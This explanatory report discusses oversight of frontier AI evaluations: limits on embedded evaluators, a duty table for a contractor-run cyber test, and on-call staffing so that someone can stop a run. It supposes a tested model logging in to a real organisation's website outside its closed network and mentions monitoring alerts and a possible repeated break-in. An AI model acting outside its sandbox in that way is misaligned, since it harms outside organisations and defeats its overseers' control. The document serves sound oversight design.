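The limits on conversation may matter most for finding out who knew what. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. An engineer's unanswered warning is likely to be in those messages, and the engineer may not want OpenAI to know about talking to the evaluators. OpenAI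 replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Evaluators may also have too much to read. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The earlier investigation of the Hugging Face break-in supports him. Its three researchers had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

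Even an evaluator with enough time and access has to persuade somebody to act. The published terms described here cover what evaluators may see and publish, with no mention of a power to stop a run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on a developer's decisions. A board could increase that influence by requiring the security officer to answer each serious finding in writing within a fixed time.

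### A contractor's cyber evaluation

Suppose a developer hires a contractor to run a high-risk cyber evaluation of an unreleased model. The contractor builds a closed network of imitation companies for the model to attack. The table shows one way to divide the duties, using Raftari's four roles with a single accountable officer above them.

| Duty | Who does it | Where two owners could each assume the other will act | What the accountable officer does |
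|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the test | The developer's programme owner | Little risk, if only one signature counts | Sets the level of danger at which a test also needs her signature |
| Check the environment | The contractor's environment owner; the developer's security lead repeats the check | Gap: each may rely on the other's check | Refuses to let the test start without both recorded results |
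| Watch the run | The contractor watches the network; the developer watches the model | Gap: each may think the other arranged a suspicious event | Names one person on each shift to receive both sets of alerts |
| Stop the run | The security lead, or whoever is on duty at either company | Gap: the contractor may wait for its client, and the client for the contractor | Confirms in writing that any of them may stop it without asking her |
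| Notify outsiders | The incident lead writes to the victim; the contractor warns its other clients | Gap: each company may expect the other to write to the victim | Sends the notice herself if the incident lead misses the deadline |
| Permit a restart | The accountable officer, with the security lead's agreement | Gap without her: the programme owner and the incident lead may each treat the other's silence as consent | Signs, or refuses to |

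When a contractor and a developer share the job of monitoring a test, both can miss a mistake. Raftari reports that in tests at both Anthropic and Google, a fictional target shared its name with a real organisation. Suppose the model logs in to the real organisation's website. The contractor's technician sees traffic leaving the network and assumes that the developer allowed it for this test. The developer's reviewer sees a login at a company with the expected name and assumes that the contractor built the site. Either could discover the mistake by asking the other, but neither has a reason to ask. A person who received both alerts would see that the site was on the real internet.

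A well-written contract could close most of these gaps without an officer. But somebody still has to notice any gap the contract leaves and settle disputes between the two companies while the model is running. The four owners can't easily do this themselves, because at least one works for a different employer and none has authority over the others.

The officer becomes a bottleneck if people call her before they act. If a technician has to reach a reviewer, who then has to reach the security lead, who then has to reach the officer, and each step takes 15 minutes, the model keeps running for another 45 minutes. The person who sees the problem should stop the run and report it afterwards.

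The rule is meant to delay restarts somewhat. Waiting slows research, but restarting too early may let the model repeat the break-in. The officer can still fail by approving every request, which Raftari calls "nominal approval". A company could check for this, as Raftari suggests, by planting forbidden or ambiguous requests among the real ones and counting how many the officer rejects.

### Deputies and night duty

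An officer who works 42 hours a week is on duty for only a quarter of the week. According to the dates OpenAI gives, its monitoring alerts of June 27, July 5, July 19 and September 20 all came on weekends. The July 19 alert came at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. Four alerts are too few to show that weekends are more dangerous, but an officer available only on weekdays could have missed all of them.

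Keeping one qualified person awake and on duty at all times takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week. If each person works five shifts a week, the company needs at least five people, and probably six to cover holidays and illness. A smaller developer could instead keep staff on call and page them when needed, or run its most dangerous evaluations only when someone is watching.

A deputy on duty needs the officer's full authority to stop work, without having to wake the officer first. The deputy is responsible for the decision, and the officer remains accountable for it, including for whether the deputy knew enough to decide. Each shift should therefore hand over a short written list of unexplained events, including those already judged harmless, so that the next deputy knows more than OpenAI's on-call staff did on June 27.

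Paging the officer and two deputies together has the same weakness as a shared mailbox, because each may assume that another will respond. It is safer to page one person and move to the next if there is no reply within a few minutes. If each of the three independently misses one page in ten, one alert in a thousand will go unanswered. The real figure will be higher, since a fault in the paging system would affect all of them.

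For longer absences, the board should name an acting officer on the day the post falls vacant and tell the contractors and outside contacts who would otherwise keep calling the previous officer. The acting officer shouldn't come from the team whose evaluations need approval, even if its members know the systems best. If nobody on the list answers at night, the run should stop automatically, as OpenAI was planning in August, and the officer can explain the lost work later.
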